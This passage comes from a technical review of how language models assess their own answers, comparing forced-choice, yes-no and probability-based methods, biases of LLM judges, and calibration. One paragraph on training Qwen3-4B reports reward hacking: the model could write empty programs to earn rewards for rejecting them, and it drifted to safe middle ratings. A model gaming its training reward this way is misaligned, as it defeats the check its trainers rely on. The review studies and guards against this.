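| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Choices did better on four sets and worse on two. Each set had 1,000 pairs. If about half of those pairs contained one right and one wrong answer, the standard error of each choice score is roughly two points, so the differences of three to five points could be due to chance. Choices did far better on mathematics and law but far worse on misconceptions, where the model did no better than guessing.

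The comparison slightly favours forced-choice questions because Steyvers and colleagues left out some of the hardest pairs. They paired only questions that differed in consistency, which is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one. But the model had to choose before writing either answer, so it was predicting its success rather than reviewing finished answers.

The mathematics result is the best sign that forced choices can reveal evidence that ratings miss. GPT-4.1-mini's ratings clustered around 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. After Steyvers and colleagues trained it to state a confidence based on its consistency, the ratings' AUROC on new mathematics questions rose to 0.76, about the level its choices had reached without training. The information seems to have been available before the training. On expert knowledge, however,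 training raised the ratings' AUROC to 0.68, well above the 0.55 for untrained choices, so a forced choice doesn't reveal everything a model could learn to report.

Training a model on either ratings or choices did not make it better at the other. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two as separate routines rather than as two ways of reporting one signal. Training on both together improved ratings in unfamiliar subjects for GPT-4.1-mini and for the second model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B. It also helped GPT-4.1-mini pick the question with the higher consistency, but Llama did slightly worse at this than when trained on choices alone.

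This complicates predicting forced-choice accuracy from yes-no answers, as in the 88% predicted for Gemma, because the formula assumes that answers in both formats depend on the same evidence.

### Choosing between candidate answers

The difficulty of choosing between two answers depends on where the wrong one comes from. In his temperature study, Cacioli had three small models choose among four options for 2,000 trivia questions. He chose wrong options that matched the right answer in subject and length and were unrelated to the models' own mistakes. Before collecting the data, he predicted that sensitivity in this task would match the sensitivity he calculated from the probabilities of the models' own answers, but it did not. The version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions chose correctly 97.5% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of 3.31, compared with 1.39 for its own answers.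 For Mistral 7B, the values were 2.85 and 1.97.

The forced-choice values of d' are imprecise because the scores are so close to 100%. But the gap would also appear if ready-made wrong options were easier to reject than a model's own errors, as the foils were for Gemma. A high score on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

A model's choices between answers can also be inconsistent. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026), a model compared pairs of candidate answers to the question of which snooker player was known as "The Grinder", and many of its preferences contradicted one another. If each answer had a fixed strength and the model always picked the stronger one, its choices would form a consistent order. Contradictions mean that the strength varies between comparisons or that something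 else affects the choice.

#### A claim and its negation

A forced choice can also pair a claim with its negation. Junias and Pacheco (2026) used this method in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* to find out whether a model considered each of several short answers acceptable. For the question of what to write with on a whiteboard, they gave the model two options, that chalk is suitable and that it isn't, and used its probabilities for the two option letters as evidence. In their main experiments, this worked better than having the model judge statements separately as true or false, sampling repeated replies, or asking the model how confident it was.

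This format works like a yes-no question, even though the model picks between two options. The model has only one item to judge, so it gains no second piece of evidence. It still needs a threshold for how suitable chalk must be before it chooses the positive claim. The only differences are that the model replies with a letter instead of "true" or "false" and that the prompt states both possibilities. The model judged answers supplied to it, not its own errors.

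#### Picking the best of several solutions

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of models judging their own solutions one at a time and in pairs. When a model can attempt a problem many times, the difficulty is finding a correct attempt among the failures. If the answers are numbers, one can take the most common, but this doesn't suit programs, because two correct programs rarely look the same. Singh and colleagues therefore had each model judge its own solutions without running the code or consulting an answer key.

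In the single-solution condition, the model rated each solution from 1 to 10, and the solution with the highest rating won. In the paired condition, it rated two solutions together on the same scale. The solution with the higher rating won the match, and equal ratings counted as a tie. Each match had a weight proportional to the difference between the ratings, with a small minimum. Unless the minimum applied, a 9 against a 2 counted seven times as much as a 6 against a 5. A solution's final score was its weighted share of wins.

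Comparing all pairs of 16 solutions would take 120 matches, so the procedure used at most 48. It first had every solution play a minimum number of matches. Then, like a Swiss chess tournament, it paired solutions with similar scores, where the outcome is most uncertain. On one set of programming problems, 76.3% of final answers were correct with this method, compared with 72.5% with random pairings.

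With 16 solutions per problem, paired judgments led to better final choices in programming and mathematics:

| Model and test | Gain over single ratings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, CodeContests (programming) | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, CodeContests | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 10.0 |
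| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 6.7 |

The largest gain is also one of the least certain, because the mathematics contest has only 30 problems, so a ten-point gain is only three more problems solved. The programming results are consistent and rest on more problems. Singh and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in Python software. The model wrote eight possible repairs for each fault. Taking the first repair solved 26.3% of the cases, choosing by single ratings solved 28.3%, and choosing by paired judgments solved 33.3%. When judging the repairs, the model saw only the description of the fault and the proposed changes.

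Single ratings often failed because the model gave top marks to nearly everything. In one problem, 4 of the 16 solutions were correct, but 12 received 10 out of 10. If all four correct solutions were among those 12, picking one of the 12 at random would succeed one time in three. The rating procedure chose a program that was too slow for large inputs, but when the model compared the programs in pairs, it preferred one with a faster method. In another problem, the only correct solution got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10, yet the correct one won its paired comparisons.

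Both examples show why a model's choice between two answers is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The model found the better program by comparing two methods, which a reviewer could do with anyone's programs. The winning solution may also be wrong, because the tournament produces a winner even if all 16 attempts fail.

Both conditions in *V1* used ratings from 1 to 10, and the paired condition allowed ties, so the paper is also not a pure test of yes-no questions against forced choices. With 48 matches among 16 solutions, each solution got six ratings on average in the paired condition, but only one in the single-solution condition. Averaging several noisy ratings improves a ranking even without any comparison. When Singh and colleagues gave both conditions 64 requests for writing and judging combined, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on the programming tests with pairs and about 33% with single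 ratings. But in the single-solution condition, they used the extra requests for more solutions, not for rating the same ones again. Rating each solution alone several times would separate the effect of comparison from the effect of averaging.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to write programs and judge them in pairs at the same time. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating earned a reward only if it was at least 0.8 for a correct program or at most 0.2 for a wrong one. Without this rule, the model learned to give everything a safe middle rating. With it, a model that is 60% sure a program is correct does best by giving it the top rating, so the rule rewards clear verdicts rather than calibrated confidence.

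Singh and colleagues also trained only on pairs with at least one correct program. Otherwise, the model could make judging easier for itself by writing empty programs, then earn rewards for correctly rejecting them. On LiveCodeBench v5, the resulting model scored 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for one trained on single ratings.

### The dispute over grammar judgments

Linguists have tested the same sentences with single judgments and with paired comparisons, and drawn opposite conclusions. Their dispute shows how much the format can change the apparent result, though it isn't about models' own errors.

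Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were correct, and each model judged every sentence ten times. The models answered yes 74.7% of the time and were right 57% of the time. None did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Eighty people judged the same sentences and were far better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models were biased towards answering yes and were not sensitive to grammatical violations.

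Because half of the sentences were grammatical, the hit and false-alarm rates follow from the published totals:

| Model | Yes answers | Correct | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 51% | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| text-davinci-003 | 89% | 56% | 95% | 84% | 0.64 | −1.30 |
| ChatGPT | 75% | 57% | 82% | 68% | 0.45 | −0.69 |

The model with the lowest accuracy, text-davinci-003, has the highest d'. It also leans towards yes about as strongly as Gemma does on its trivia answers. Dentella and colleagues calculated d' separately for each of eight grammatical phenomena and found an average of 0.63. A d' of 0.63 predicts correct answers on 67% of forced choices, so the models had some sensitivity, though not much.

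#### Comparing probabilities without asking

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical version. Accuracy was at or near 100% for every phenomenon except sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, on which people also did poorly.

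Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence instead of asking the models to choose, so this was not a forced choice in the usual sense. The result shows that the models' predictions reflect grammar, but not that the models could report whether a sentence is grammatical.

They also repeated the single-sentence test with the instructions people had received, which asked for C (correct) or N (not correct). The lean towards yes disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002, though text-davinci-003 stayed near chance. This suggests that much of text-davinci-003's lean came from the wording of the reply rather than a low threshold for calling a sentence grammatical. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, outperformed the people.

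In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that Hu and colleagues had applied different standards to people and models. They developed the argument in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (Leivada, Dentella and Günther, 2024). People had judged single sentences, while models were tested on pairs, which gave them an advantage. Leivada and colleagues argued that a sentence is either grammatical or not, whatever it is paired with, and that people can tell without a comparison. If sentence probabilities measured grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They found that the best possible cut-off in Hu and colleagues' data classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. For 13 other models and two sets of sentences, the figures ranged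 from 55% to 61%.

They also criticised the test with the letters C and N. The older models had sometimes produced irrelevant text, such as "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", and Hu and colleagues had counted this reply as a correct C. When all such replies were marked wrong, the people again outperformed both older models. The newer models might have scored better because the test sentences had been available online.

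#### How both results can be right

Under signal detection theory, a model can be nearly perfect on pairs but only 60% accurate with a single cut-off. A sentence's probability depends on its length and the rarity of its words as well as its grammar. Length and word rarity vary so much between sentences that they outweigh the effect of grammar when one cut-off is applied to every sentence. In a pair that differs by one feature, they are almost the same on both sides, so their effects cancel out.

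With the threshold in the middle, 60% correct corresponds to a d' of about 0.51. For two items whose evidence has a correlation of ρ, the accuracy of a comparison is:

paired accuracy = Φ(d'/√(2(1 − ρ)))

Accuracy is 64% for unrelated sentences, where ρ is 0, and 95% when ρ is 0.95. A correlation that high is plausible for two sentences that share nearly all their words. So the models can have learned the grammatical rules, as Hu and colleagues argue, while the probability of a single sentence is almost useless for judging its grammar, as Leivada and colleagues argue.

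The objection about single judgments matters in practice for self-assessment, because a user who receives one answer has no matched counterpart to compare it with. A score from closely matched pairs is weak evidence of how well the model, or anyone reading its probabilities, could flag that answer without seeing an alternative.

#### Asking both questions about the same sentences

Unlike the earlier studies, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) used a forced choice, a yes-no question and sentence probabilities on the same material. Pasternak tested whether models understand emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", the reply "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. He wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and italics, and gave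 them to 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

Small models did badly with both kinds of question, although their sentence probabilities were better than chance. In larger models, forced choices generally beat yes-no questions, and in a few they also beat sentence probabilities. Gemma 4 31B had the best result overall, getting 95.3% of the pairs right with forced choices.

Two of the usual explanations, a bias towards yes and the extra evidence from a second sentence, cannot account for the forced choice's advantage over yes-no questions. For the yes-no questions, Pasternak compared the log odds of "yes" for the good sentence with the log odds of "yes" for the bad one, rather than judging each reply against a fixed threshold. He marked the pair as right if the good sentence had the higher value. A constant bias towards yes cancels out in this comparison, which also uses both sentences,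 as the forced choice does. He presented each forced choice in both orders and combined the results, which cancels a constant preference for A or B.

The remaining difference is in the evidence the model is given. Pasternak suggests that showing the sentences side by side makes clear what the model should judge, since they differ only in emphasis. A model given one sentence and asked whether it is "acceptable" may not treat emphasis as relevant. He notes that better instructions might therefore improve the yes-no results.

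In a second experiment, he replaced the familiar markers around the emphasised word with random strings of symbols. Yes-no accuracy fell to about chance. Forced-choice accuracy fell less than the accuracy of sentence probabilities, and the number of cases in which forced choices were significantly better rose from five to twelve.

If the same holds when models judge their own answers, they could do better on a forced choice than their yes-no verdicts predict, because seeing the second answer helps them notice a flaw in the first that they would otherwise have missed. Gemma might then exceed the predicted 88%, but the extra accuracy would not reflect knowledge it had when it saw its answer alone. A fair test would use wrong answers that the model wrote itself and score the yes-no questions as Pasternak did, from their log odds across the same pairs.

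## Biases in forced choices and how to control them

A forced choice removes the bias towards answering yes but leaves other biases. A model may favour the answer that comes first, the one labelled A, or the longer or more confident-sounding one. These preferences can hide what the model knows. They can also give it a high score without any knowledge, for instance if the right answers are usually longer.

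Most of the evidence on biases in forced choices comes from models judging between answers that other models wrote. Self-assessment uses the same format, but the biases may differ in size.

### Position and letter

Position bias varies widely between model judges. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, reanalysed 65,208 comparisons by model judges. When one judge, a version of Llama 70B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, saw the same two responses in both orders, it chose the first response more than 99% of the time. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, had GPT-4 compare answers in ten Indian languages, and its verdict stayed the same in over 90% of the pairs they repeated in reverse order. According to *DIAL* (2026), sensitivity to order also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the favoured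 position also differed between models when judges chose a score from a printed list.

The first answer usually carries the letter A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. Varying both separates them. Suppose a model's log odds of choosing a particular answer are as follows:

| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Shown second | 0.6 | −0.4 |

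The average of all four values, 0.8, is the model's preference for the answer itself. The first row averages 1.5 and the second 0.1, so being first adds 0.7 and being second subtracts 0.7. In the same way, the letter A adds 0.5 and the letter B subtracts 0.5. An ordinary swap uses only the top left and bottom right cells, which also average 0.8. It therefore removes both biases if they add up, but it can't show which bias affected the model's choices.

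### Swapping the order

Let b be the model's lean towards the first position, in the same units as the evidence. When the right answer comes first, the lean adds to the evidence for it, and when the right answer comes second, the lean works against it:

accuracy with the right answer first = Φ((d' + b)/√2)

accuracy with the right answer second = Φ((d' − b)/√2)

Applying z to the two accuracies gives z1 and z2. Adding them cancels b, and subtracting them cancels d':

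d' = (z1 + z2)/√2

b = (z1 − z2)/√2

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when the right answer comes first and 65% when it comes second. Then z1 is 1.645 and z2 is 0.385, which gives a d' of 1.44 and a b of 0.89. Without the lean toward the first answer, accuracy would be Φ(1.44/√2), or about 84%. The mean of the two accuracies is only 80%, because the lean raises accuracy by 11 points when the right answer comes first and lowers it by 19 when it comes second.

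Some studies leave out the division by √2. *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, in which people compared musical intervals, treats accuracy in the first position as the hit rate and the error rate in the second as the false-alarm rate. Without the division, the same 95% and 65% give a d' of 2.03.

Showing each order equally often therefore does not fully correct for position bias. An analysis that averages over both orders and ignores position underestimates a judge's sensitivity, which Liu and colleagues define as how strongly the judge's log odds respond to a difference in quality. They calculated that for answers of nearly equal quality, the estimate is about 1 − D² times the true value, where D is the share of first choices minus the share of second choices between equally good answers. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a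 D of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value. In real data, averaging over both orders gave an estimate for one judge, Llama 4 Scout, that was 54% of the value Liu and colleagues obtained by modelling position explicitly.

If token probabilities are available, an analyst can correct each pair separately. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give the algebra, which apart from a constant factor is:

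preference for an answer = (log odds when first + log odds when second)/2

lean towards the first position = (log odds when first − log odds when second)/2

Suppose a model chooses an answer with a probability of 90% when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. The log odds are 2.20 and −0.85. Their average, 0.67, is the model's preference for the answer, which corresponds to a probability of 66%. Half their difference, 1.52, is its lean toward whichever answer comes first. Separating the preference from the lean requires testing both orders.

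These formulas assume that the lean is the same for every pair. If a model picks by position only when it can't tell the answers apart, the raw mean of 80% is the better estimate, as with interval bias in people. The formulas also fail when the lean is extreme. A model that nearly always picks the first answer has an accuracy near 100% when the correct answer comes first and near 0% when it comes second, and a few chance errors can change d' greatly.

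### Discarding contradictory choices

Another common procedure is to show every pair in both orders and drop the pairs on which the model contradicts itself. This measures accuracy on the easier pairs. If the evidence is the same in both orders, the model in the example is right both times on 65% of the pairs, wrong both times on 5%, and contradicts itself on 30%. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs is 65/70, or 93%, compared with the 84% it would reach on all pairs without the lean.

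This procedure can make a more biased model look better. If b were 2 instead of 0.89 and d' stayed at 1.44, the model would contradict itself on about 65% of the pairs and score 98% on the rest.

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, keep contradictory pairs but pick the winner of each at random. With a single judge, the model gets half credit on average for each contradiction, so its expected score is the raw mean, which is 80% in the example.

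A model can contradict itself with high confidence. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that in about 75% of the pairs where a model's preference reversed with the order of the options, its confidence was above 0.95 both times. Discarding low-confidence choices would therefore leave most of these contradictions in the data.

### Length, tone and other features

Swapping the order of the answers does not reduce a preference for long or confident ones, because each answer keeps its length and tone in either position. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how much such features influence a judge. Their judges were four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

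In the first of two experiments, the judges evaluated pairs of answers to open-ended questions from MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. Another model then rewrote the answer that the judge had liked less, with instructions to change the tone but not the facts, and the judge evaluated the pair again. In the pairwise condition, the judge chose A, B or a tie, and the researchers combined its replies from both orders. In the absolute condition, it scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The table shows how often the judge's preference flipped:

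| Feature added to the less preferred answer | Pairwise | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordy, complex language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| Flattering, agreeable tone | 34.9% | 9.7% |

Larger judges were not clearly more resistant. When judging pairs, the largest Llama model flipped in 38% of cases and the smallest in 33%. A flip is not necessarily an error, because these questions have no answer key and a rewritten answer may be clearer.

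The second experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs, and a program checked objectively whether an answer followed them. When both answers followed all three, judges who scored them separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke some of the instructions but had an assertive tone, direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two. Separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before. The judges had been told to assess only the formatting and to ignore length and order, so instructing judges to be objective is not enough to prevent this bias.

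Separate scores are stable partly because they are coarse. Two answers with the same score often remain tied after a small change, but coarse scores can also hide real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), separate scores out of 100 were identical for 67% of response pairs. When GPT-5 compared responses directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of cases and detected differences that the scores had hidden.

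Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found earlier that whether a model judges better by comparing two answers or by scoring them separately depends on the pairs. On 319 pairs in which one answer looked good but did not follow the instruction, GPT-4o-mini was right 68% of the time when it compared the answers and 78% when it scored them separately. On ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, it was right 67% of the time when comparing and 62% when scoring separately. Part of this reversal may come from a difference in scoring method. Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores, which often tie, for the ordinary pairs, and finer scores based on token probabilities for the misleading ones.

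In 64 of 100 comparisons that the judge got wrong, its explanation correctly described the flaw in the worse answer, but it still chose that answer. Analysing each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 68% to 78%, but lowered it on the ordinary pairs from 67% to 64%.

### When comparison helps and when it misleads

Singh and colleagues found, contrary to Tripathi and colleagues, that models chose better among their own programs when they judged them in pairs. Guan and Du also found an advantage for comparison when models judged eight candidate solutions on several aspects, such as logical soundness. The models either approved or rejected each solution alone or compared two solutions. Across three models and five kinds of task, comparison did better than approval and two other methods in 14 of 15 combinations. It also used more requests,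 because seven matches in both orders take 14 requests per aspect, while eight approvals take eight.

The conflict most likely comes from how the two answers in a pair differ. In both these studies, one model wrote all the candidates for a given problem. The candidates probably had a similar tone and format, so they differed mainly in method and result. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately added an attractive but irrelevant difference, and Jeong and colleagues used misleading pairs that contain one by design.

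Signal detection theory predicts both results. If the wrong answer has an irrelevant attraction worth f standard deviations of evidence, the formula used for the grammar pairs, in which ρ is the correlation between the evidence for the two items, becomes:

paired accuracy = Φ((d' − f)/√(2(1 − ρ)))

With a d' of 1, this gives:

| | No irrelevant attraction (f = 0) | Strong irrelevant attraction (f = 1.5) |
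|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answers (ρ = 0) | 76% | 36% |
| Very similar answers (ρ = 0.9) | 99% | 13% |

Similarity between the answers magnifies whatever difference remains, relevant or not.

How much a bias affects a choice depends on how much the two answers really differ. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave AI judges two answers with the same substance, one of which also displayed source labels and other signs of citation. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%, although all three could declare a tie. When one answer was clearly right and the other clearly wrong, accuracy was at least 93%, even when the wrong answer had the citations.

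A forced-choice test of whether a model recognises its own errors works best when each pair contains a right and a wrong attempt by that model at the same question. Pairing its wrong answer with one from an answer key adds a difference in style, and models may favour their own style. In the study by Watts and colleagues, GPT-4 as a judge ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than people did. A model with such a preference could seem unaware of its errors.

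Even a model's own attempts can differ in length. The algebra for order bias also works for length bias if z1 comes from pairs in which the right answer is longer, z2 comes from pairs in which it is shorter, and both groups are equally hard. Another remedy is to remove differences in presentation before the comparison. Zhao and colleagues had a model reduce each answer to a record of its content before comparing the records, which cost more than five times as much as a single comparison.

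### Pairs without a single right answer

A forced choice always selects one answer, even when both are right or both are wrong. If a model is right 75% of the time and a tester randomly pairs its answers to different questions, only 37.5% of the pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. Both answers are right in about 56% of pairs and wrong in about 6%. Two attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so pairing them produces even fewer mixed pairs.

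Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot reveal how many pairs are ties. For example, a model that chooses answers from source X over those from source Y in 70% of comparisons may have a real preference in every pair, favoring X in 70% of them. Or it may prefer X in only 40% of the pairs and see no difference in the other 60%, choosing X in half of those, which also gives 70%.

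In a study by Watts and colleagues, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers and could declare a tie. When human annotators had found made-up content in both answers, GPT-4 picked one in 87% of cases, and people picked one in 53%. The human figure is a majority vote of three annotators, and counting three-way splits as ties lowers it somewhat. One bad answer may be better written than the other, so picking one is not always a mistake.

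GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, so the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. This is also clearer evidence of bias than the GPT-4 example, because the two answers had the same substance. A tester who saw only the choices might conclude that GPT-5.5 knew which answer was right.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by scoring only mixed pairs, which have one right answer and one wrong one. In one of their comparisons of single and paired judgments, Singh and colleagues counted only problems for which the model had written both right and wrong solutions. This measures sensitivity well but shows little about how well the method works in use, where both answers may be wrong and nobody has marked them. Researchers can include some pairs with two wrong answers as a check. If the model's token probabilities are as one-sided for these pairs as for mixed ones,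 a strong preference is not evidence that the chosen answer is right.

### Allowing ties brings a threshold back

Guan and Du let their judges reply "no preference", because a forced choice between two equally good or equally bad solutions would only add noise. But a model that may declare a tie has to decide how large a difference must be before it chooses. If it declares a tie whenever the difference in evidence is smaller than t, then for a model without a position bias:

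share of right choices = Φ((d' − t)/√2)

share of wrong choices = Φ((−d' − t)/√2)

With a d' of 1.44 and a t of 1, the model is right on 62% of mixed pairs, wrong on 4%, and declares a tie on 34%. Its accuracy is 94% if we ignore ties and 79% if we count each tie as half a right choice. Without the tie option, its accuracy would be 84% on the same evidence.

The wording of the prompt can move this threshold a lot. Zhao and colleagues tested five prompts, from a plain request for a preference to strict rules that called for ties. In one set of 100 pairs, both answers reached the same correct result, but the answer with citations skipped a step in the supporting argument. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time with the plain prompt and 2% of the time with the strictest one. A prompt of intermediate strictness, which put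 correctness first, reduced the rate at which Claude chose the complete answer to 71.5%. If the question is only which answer is correct, these pairs should be judged ties, so the prompt needs to state what counts as a difference.

A single tie option also fails to distinguish between judging both answers right and judging both wrong. To separate these judgments, a tester can keep the forced choice to measure sensitivity and then ask a yes-no question about each answer. The yes-no answers also depend on the model's threshold for saying yes, but that threshold doesn't affect the forced choice.

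### Checklist for a forced-choice test

- Show the right answer first and second equally often, and report both accuracies. Calculate d' from z1 + z2 and state whether the formula divides by √2.
- Record the token probabilities of the two options where possible, and average the log odds over both orders.
- Keep contradictory pairs in the analysis. If a study has discarded them, look for the share it discarded before comparing its accuracy with others.
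- Take both answers from the model under test, with the same prompt, and give accuracy separately for pairs in which the right answer is longer and shorter.
- State how many pairs had exactly one right answer, and include some in which both were wrong.
- If the model could declare a tie, report the shares of right choices, wrong choices and ties, and try a second wording of the tie instruction.

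## Turning choices into calibrated probabilities

Forced choices alone cannot produce calibrated confidence. They can rank answers from least to most likely to be right, but they don't show how many are right. Turning the ranking into probabilities requires either checking a sample of answers for correctness or relying on the model's own probability estimates, which may be wrong.

### What Bradley-Terry scores leave open

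The Bradley-Terry model, one of the systems that Shrivastava and colleagues used to score answers from pairs, is easiest to read in log odds. If θ is the natural logarithm of an answer's strength, then:

probability of choosing answer i over answer j = logistic(θ_i − θ_j)

The function logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts log odds into a probability. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score does not change the probability. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which applies the model to research papers, notes that the scores are unique only up to a constant added to all of them.

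A gap of 1 between two answers' scores means that the model prefers the higher-scoring answer in 73% of pairings. Those answers could be 90% and 80% likely to be right, or 40% and 20%. The gap measures how consistently the model prefers one answer, so if the model always picked an answer with a 90% chance of being right over one with an 89% chance, the best-fitting gap would be infinite. The penalty that Shrivastava and colleagues put on extreme scores keeps such gaps finite but also partly determines their size.

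They then rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, which keeps their ranking but doesn't turn them into probabilities. For example, scores of −1, 0 and 3 become 0, 0.25 and 1. These values would be wrong as probabilities if all three answers were right, because they would mean that the first answer is certainly wrong and only the last is certainly right.

The scores also depend on which other answers are in the set. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation systems, avoids this by comparing each new system with a fixed set of anchors. An evaluator could likewise compare each new answer from a model with a fixed set of the model's earlier answers, so that its score would stay the same when others are added.

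Comparing all pairs of 1,000 answers would take 499,500 requests. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) therefore recommends comparing only some of the pairs and using Bradley-Terry to combine the results. Shrivastava and colleagues used 5 to 15 comparisons per question and found no further gain for GPT-4o after ten.

### Fitting a curve to marked answers

The standard way to get from scores to probabilities is to mark a few hundred answers and fit a curve. One common curve, known as Platt scaling, is:

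P(right) = logistic(a + b × score)

A fitted curve converts each score into a probability. The score can come from comparisons, token probabilities or stated confidence. Software chooses the curve's parameters, a and b, to make the observed marks most probable. The parameter a sets the overall level of the probability, and b sets how quickly it rises with the score. The evaluator then checks the curve on marked answers that were not used to fit it.

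With b = 1.5 and a = 1, an answer with a score of 0 has a 73% chance of being right, and one with a score of 1 has a 92% chance. On harder questions, a might be −1, and the same scores would mean 27% and 62%. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the comparisons would not reveal the change.

Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions. It sorts the answers by score and fits the best set of steps that never goes down. Suppose five answers, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right. The second and third are out of order, so the method pools them and gives each a 50% probability of being right. The first gets 0% and the last two get 100%. With so few marked answers, the method can overfit badly.

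*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) shows that calibration depends heavily on question difficulty. GPT-4o's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.07 on TriviaQA, where it got 90% of the questions right, and 0.45 on SimpleQA, where it got 35% right. When the SimpleQA prompt listed the right answer among four options, accuracy rose to 73% and the error fell to 0.04. A calibration curve fitted to one of these conditions would be wrong for the others.

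Sometimes a full refit is unnecessary. In label shift, the success rate changes, but the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each keep the same distribution. Then b stays the same and a shifts by the change in the log odds of success, so an estimate of the new accuracy is enough to correct the curve. For example, if a starts at 1, a fall in accuracy from 75% to 29% moves it to −1. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes label shift from covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of success on each kind does not. The two need different corrections, and a new task may fit neither description.

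Marking answers from the new task is safer than relying on marks from an old one. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026), isotonic curves fitted to 250 marked prompts from the new task generally did better than curves fitted to 500 from the old task. A method that combined the 500 old marks with 500 unmarked prompts from the new task closed a median of 87% of the gap.

### Correcting the probability of "yes"

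An evaluator with access to token probabilities can skip the comparisons and ask a yes-no question about each answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% and "no" 5%, or log odds of 2.94 for "yes". If the average log odds of "yes" on a balanced set of marked questions are 2, the correction that Bhatt and Ivanova use subtracts that average, leaving 0.94, which is a probability of 72%.

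That 72% assumes that half of the answers are right, as in the balanced set. If the model is right 75% of the time, adding ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to the log odds gives 89%. This assumes that the model's log odds have the right scale. If they should be halved before adding 1.10, the result is 83%. Fitting both a and b corrects for the share of right answers and the scale, using the same marked answers.

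Bhatt and Ivanova found that accuracy improved little beyond 100 balanced questions. For self-assessment, a balanced set of that size would need 50 wrong answers, and a model that is right 75% of the time must answer about 200 questions to produce them.

Graded answers can be used to turn even a bare yes or no into a probability. Of the trivia answers Gemma endorsed, 81% were right, compared with 15% of those it rejected. Replacing its "yes" with 81% and its "no" with 15% gives calibrated probabilities for similar questions, but only two different ones.

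Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested recalibrated yes-no probabilities on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to answer 500 factual questions and got about 47% right. Moon then asked them whether each answer was correct, averaged the probability of "correct" over both orders of the options, and recalibrated it with isotonic curves, which were always tested on questions left out of the fit. A program accepted an answer only if its recalibrated probability exceeded a threshold. For comparison, Moon gave the models the threshold in a separate prompt and let them reply with an answer or "I abstain".

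| Threshold | Accepted by the program | Right among these | Answered by the model's own choice | Right among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 71% | 7% | 82% |
| 75% | 17% | 82% | 9% | 84% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% | 8% | 81% |

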